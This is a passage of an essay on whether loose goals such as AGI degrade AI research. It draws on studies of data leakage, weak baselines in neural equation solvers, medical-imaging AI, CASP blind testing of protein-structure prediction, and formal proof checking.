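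Kapoor and Narayanan also examined four papers that reported that complex machine-learning models could predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method that is decades old. The goal was quite precise, since the data recorded whether a war had broken out, but all four papers had leaks. One team, for example, had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which gave the model information about the test data. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found these errors just by reading the papers.

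### Doctors and machines

Medical researchers often have a precise goal too, such as detecting a disease in a scan as accurately as a specialist. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 studies that compared deep learning with doctors at reading medical images. In 61 of the abstracts, researchers said AI did at least as well as the doctors. But 58 of the studies had a high risk of bias, and the median number of experts in the comparison was only four. Just six studies tested the AI in a real clinic. Researchers called AI superior in 23 abstracts, and in none of those did they mention that it still needed testing on new patients.

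One of the few randomised trials shows why such testing matters. An AI system that had diagnosed cataracts in children with 98% accuracy in an earlier study was 87% accurate in a trial with 350 children, compared with 99% for senior consultants. But in another trial, doctors who had an AI system to point out possible growths during a colonoscopy found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients, compared with 20% for doctors without it. If a study is badly designed, we therefore can't tell from it whether the AI system is good or bad.

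Nagendran and colleagues did not compare these studies with studies of other diagnostic tools, so we don't know whether AI research is unusually weak. But narrowing the task further doesn't seem to be enough. A later review, *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence*, covers 27 studies of a single task, detecting swelling of the optic nerve. Most of them did not meet a published standard for reporting such research.

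### Faster than a slow rival

Research on fluid equations has an even clearer goal. Engineers use partial differential equations to describe, for example, how air flows around a wing. Ordinary programs can solve these equations approximately, but very accurate solutions take a long time, so researchers have trained neural networks to solve them faster.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers that claimed to beat an ordinary solver on equations of this kind. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some researchers compared a fast but rough neural network with a slow but precise solver. This doesn't show that the network is faster at the same accuracy, since an ordinary solver can also give up accuracy for speed. Other researchers chose an inefficient solver when much better ones were available.

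McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, and the ordinary solver did better in seven. One network that was supposed to be 24 times faster was 10 times slower. Another, advertised as up to 1,000 times faster, was only 7 times faster. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simpler problems, so we shouldn't assume that seven in ten of all such claims would fail.

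They also found signs of selective reporting. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad experimental results, 220 mentioned only good ones and none mentioned only bad ones. Among the 76 winning papers, 80% of the abstracts compared the network's speed or computing needs with those of an ordinary solver. Among 60 papers on a type of network that researchers know to be slower, only 8% of the abstracts did. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a paper had to report speed or computing needs somewhere to be one of the 76. But only 12% of the papers on the slower networks mentioned relative speed or computing needs anywhere, even though every potential user would want to know them.

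McGreivy and Hakim attribute some of this to a lack of expertise. Machine-learning researchers often don't know which solver is best, and the people who design solvers rarely publish benchmarks. But they mostly blame researchers' freedom to choose which equations, measures and results to report after seeing the outcomes, combined with rewards for positive findings.

The field had not agreed on what counted as a fair comparison, so a critic of loose goals could reply that this goal was loose after all. That is partly true, and agreed rules would have helped. But the disagreement is easy to settle once somebody runs the fair comparison, because nobody can defend a network that is 10 times slower by redefining speed.

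### Whether the narrow fields are a fair comparison

These cases show that bad experiments can occur without a grand goal, but such a goal could still do harm. Similarly, many people who have never smoked get lung cancer, but smoking still makes it much more likely. The critics mainly claim that loose goals amplify existing faults, which could be true even if those faults occur everywhere.

Some of the narrow fields' problems may also have come from AI. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that hype about commercial AI may spill over into science. McGreivy and Hakim point out that careers and lucrative jobs in their field depend on the presumption that machine learning will be useful. If excitement about AGI strengthens this presumption, the goal of AGI affects the narrow fields too, and comparing them with AI research doesn't isolate its effect.

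But some of the leakage is too old for this to be the whole explanation. On Princeton University's list, a 2001 review of research on family relations found that all 15 papers failed to separate training data from test data. A 2012 review in molecular biology found leaks in 42 of 59 papers. Excitement about AGI probably didn't make many of these researchers careless.

### A blind test for protein structures

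As a remedy, McGreivy and Hakim suggest that scientists set problems for machine-learning researchers to solve, and they give protein structure as the example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict that shape from the sequence of amino acids. In the early 1990s, researchers seemed to be making rapid progress, but their methods did badly in practice. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) explain that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", with researchers predicting structures they already knew. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that even careful researchers can drift towards a known answer.

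In 1994 a group led by the biologist John Moult started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to rule this out. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose structures nobody has published and give the teams only the sequences. Assessors then compare the predictions with the structures found by experiment, without knowing which team made which prediction.

The main score measures how much of the chain is in the right place:

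score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true positions. The other terms are the percentages within two, four and eight ångströms. If these percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 98, the prediction scores 82. A structure that scores about 20 is largely random, and one that scores above 95 is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

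The first results were poor, and in 1997 the *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Progress later stalled for more than a decade. A precise test made it hard to pretend that the problem was solved, but it evidently was not enough to produce a solution.

In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 achieved a median score of 92.4. Before the assessors knew whose predictions these were, one of them remarked that the team had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues could check, because they had laboratory measurements of a protein whose structure they had been unable to work out for almost ten years. Nobody knew the structure, so DeepMind couldn't have copied it, but with AlphaFold2's prediction Lupas and colleagues could work it out easily.

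Two of AlphaFold2's developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call the first for research driven by a benchmark. But the CASP contest also helps people see the limits of such methods. Lupas and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold2 could predict the shape of most single proteins, but not the path by which a protein folds or how it changes when it interacts with other molecules. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues report that by the 2024 contest, predictions for most single proteins were probably as close to the experiments as experimental error allows. For RNA, deep learning did no better than older methods, and almost all predictions were poor unless a similar structure was already known.

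Research on fluid equations and protein structures both have clear goals, so goal clarity can't explain why the fluid research had so many bad comparisons. A more likely explanation is who checked the work. Researchers on fluid equations chose their own problems and the methods they compared against, and graded their own results, while in CASP other people chose the problems and graded the answers. DeepMind was pursuing AGI when it entered CASP, so its loose mission did not stop it from submitting to a very strict test.

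This suggests that weak checks do more direct damage than loose goals. But a loose goal can make it much harder for outsiders to check results. CASP's assessors can compare a prediction with a protein's measured structure, while the assessors of a contest in "understanding" would first have to agree on what counts as understanding. The critics' claim is therefore most defensible if it is about this indirect harm.

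### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can use an even stricter check. A proof checker, such as the program Lean, accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. AI systems wrote several important proofs of this kind in 2026.

In the 1990s, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. But nobody had written a complete proof that a computer could check until dozens of Anthropic's AI agents did so in 11 days under one researcher. The company described the work in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* in November 2026.

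An OpenAI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. Many practical problems, such as dividing a network into parts, are too hard to solve exactly, so programmers settle for approximations. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems exactly. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

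In November OpenAI released an AI proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. The exponent is the lowest power of n that is enough for very large grids. If n is 10,000, then n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, although the saving also depends on constant factors that the exponent leaves out. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

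The result was so surprising that those researchers might reasonably have suspected a subtle mistake in an ordinary proof. But OpenAI also supplied a version that Lean can check, so they can find out whether the argument has a gap without trusting the company or waiting for a reviewer to spend months on it.

People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, since Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong one. They also have to check whether the result is new. In the Erdős episode of 2025, the proofs that GPT-5 found were already in the literature, and a proof checker wouldn't have revealed that. Nor can people use a proof checker to determine whether a system that proves theorems is generally intelligent. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that formal verification is generally limited to problems for which people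 can precisely define a correct answer.

### The case for a grand goal

Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that AI has advanced rapidly without settled concepts. Developers measure how well a system performs, train it to do better on that measure, and repeat. They can do this without agreeing on what intelligence is, or even knowing why the system works. Farmers similarly bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Nguyen writes that the many meanings of AGI are "not problematic per se", because many important concepts are hard to define precisely.

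The same paper gives the critics some support. Nguyen warns that without a clear idea of intelligence, each research programme may judge progress by its own standards, and the results may not add up. He also thinks that finding a workable definition of AGI is a critical bottleneck. (The farmers, after all, could weigh their wheat.)

In his history of the field, he argues that early programs based on explicit rules were easier to understand than today's large neural networks, and that the statistical methods that came in between had better theory. If the goal of intelligence stayed equally loose while scientific understanding got worse, something else must have caused the change, such as a switch to methods that work well but are hard to explain. But researchers can understand a program fully and still make careless claims about it, as Drew McDermott's colleagues did when they named parts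 of their programs UNDERSTAND.

Another argument for a grand goal is that it attracts effort that no precise goal would. Nguyen points out that the Dartmouth proposal sought funding and made no attempt to define intelligence. A proposal for better chess programs might have attracted far fewer people. AlphaFold2 is a good example of how a grand goal can help. A company that wanted to build general intelligence entered a field where progress had been slow and used a technique first developed for processing language.

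But precise goals can attract people too. In 2024, 110 research groups from 22 countries took part in CASP, and the goal of landing on the Moon drew plenty of interest. We also can't know what AI researchers would have achieved with more modest aims. Even if a grand goal attracts people very well, it may be a poor standard for judging their work, so a field could use AGI to recruit researchers without mentioning it in abstracts.

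The rapid progress Nguyen describes has also been uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

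Other evidence supports this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the research organisation METR that models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This gap doesn't mean that progress on open-ended tasks has stopped.

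One likely reason for the gap is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is much easier when a computer can check the result. Performance on checkable tasks may therefore increasingly overstate how well AI does across everything people want from it, which is a problem for attempts to fix AI science by using only precisely defined tests.

### A study that could separate the causes

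Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of a loose goal on the quality of AI research. The easiest way to start would be to reanalyse the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed. Their percentages imply that about 166 of the papers used a contested definition of the ability they tested, and about 182 used a widely agreed one. Researchers could compare how often the papers in each group used representative questions, gave evidence of validity and used statistical tests.

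These groups are large enough to reveal a fairly big difference. About 16% of all the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. If the true rate were the same in both groups, the standard error of the difference between them would be about four percentage points:

√(0.16 × 0.84 × (1/166 + 1/182)) ≈ 0.039

A gap of more than about eight points would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance.

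The people who judge the experiments shouldn't know which group a paper belongs to, since a reviewer who dislikes the word "reasoning" may also judge the statistics more harshly. The organisers could replace the name of the ability with a code, as McDermott suggested for programs, and have other people decide whether the ability's definition is contested. They should also compare papers from the same year and similar venues, by teams with similar resources and similar amounts to gain.

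If papers with agreed definitions are better only because outsiders can check them more easily, then loose goals still do harm, by making papers harder to check. Comparing only papers with equally strong checks would hide this effect. The researchers should therefore report the total difference between papers with and without agreed definitions and, separately, the difference that remains among papers with similar checks.

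Even a large difference could have another cause, since cautious researchers may prefer well-defined subjects. An experiment could rule this out. Organisers could give 200 graduate students the same model, the same computing budget and a week to study it, with a prize for the most impressive finding. A random half would study whether the model can reason, and the other half would study whether it solves a certain kind of puzzle better than a named rival. Judges who don't know about the two groups would count the baselines and controls in each report. If the reasoning group used clearly fewer, the loose question would be the likely cause, because the prize and the judging were the same for everyone.
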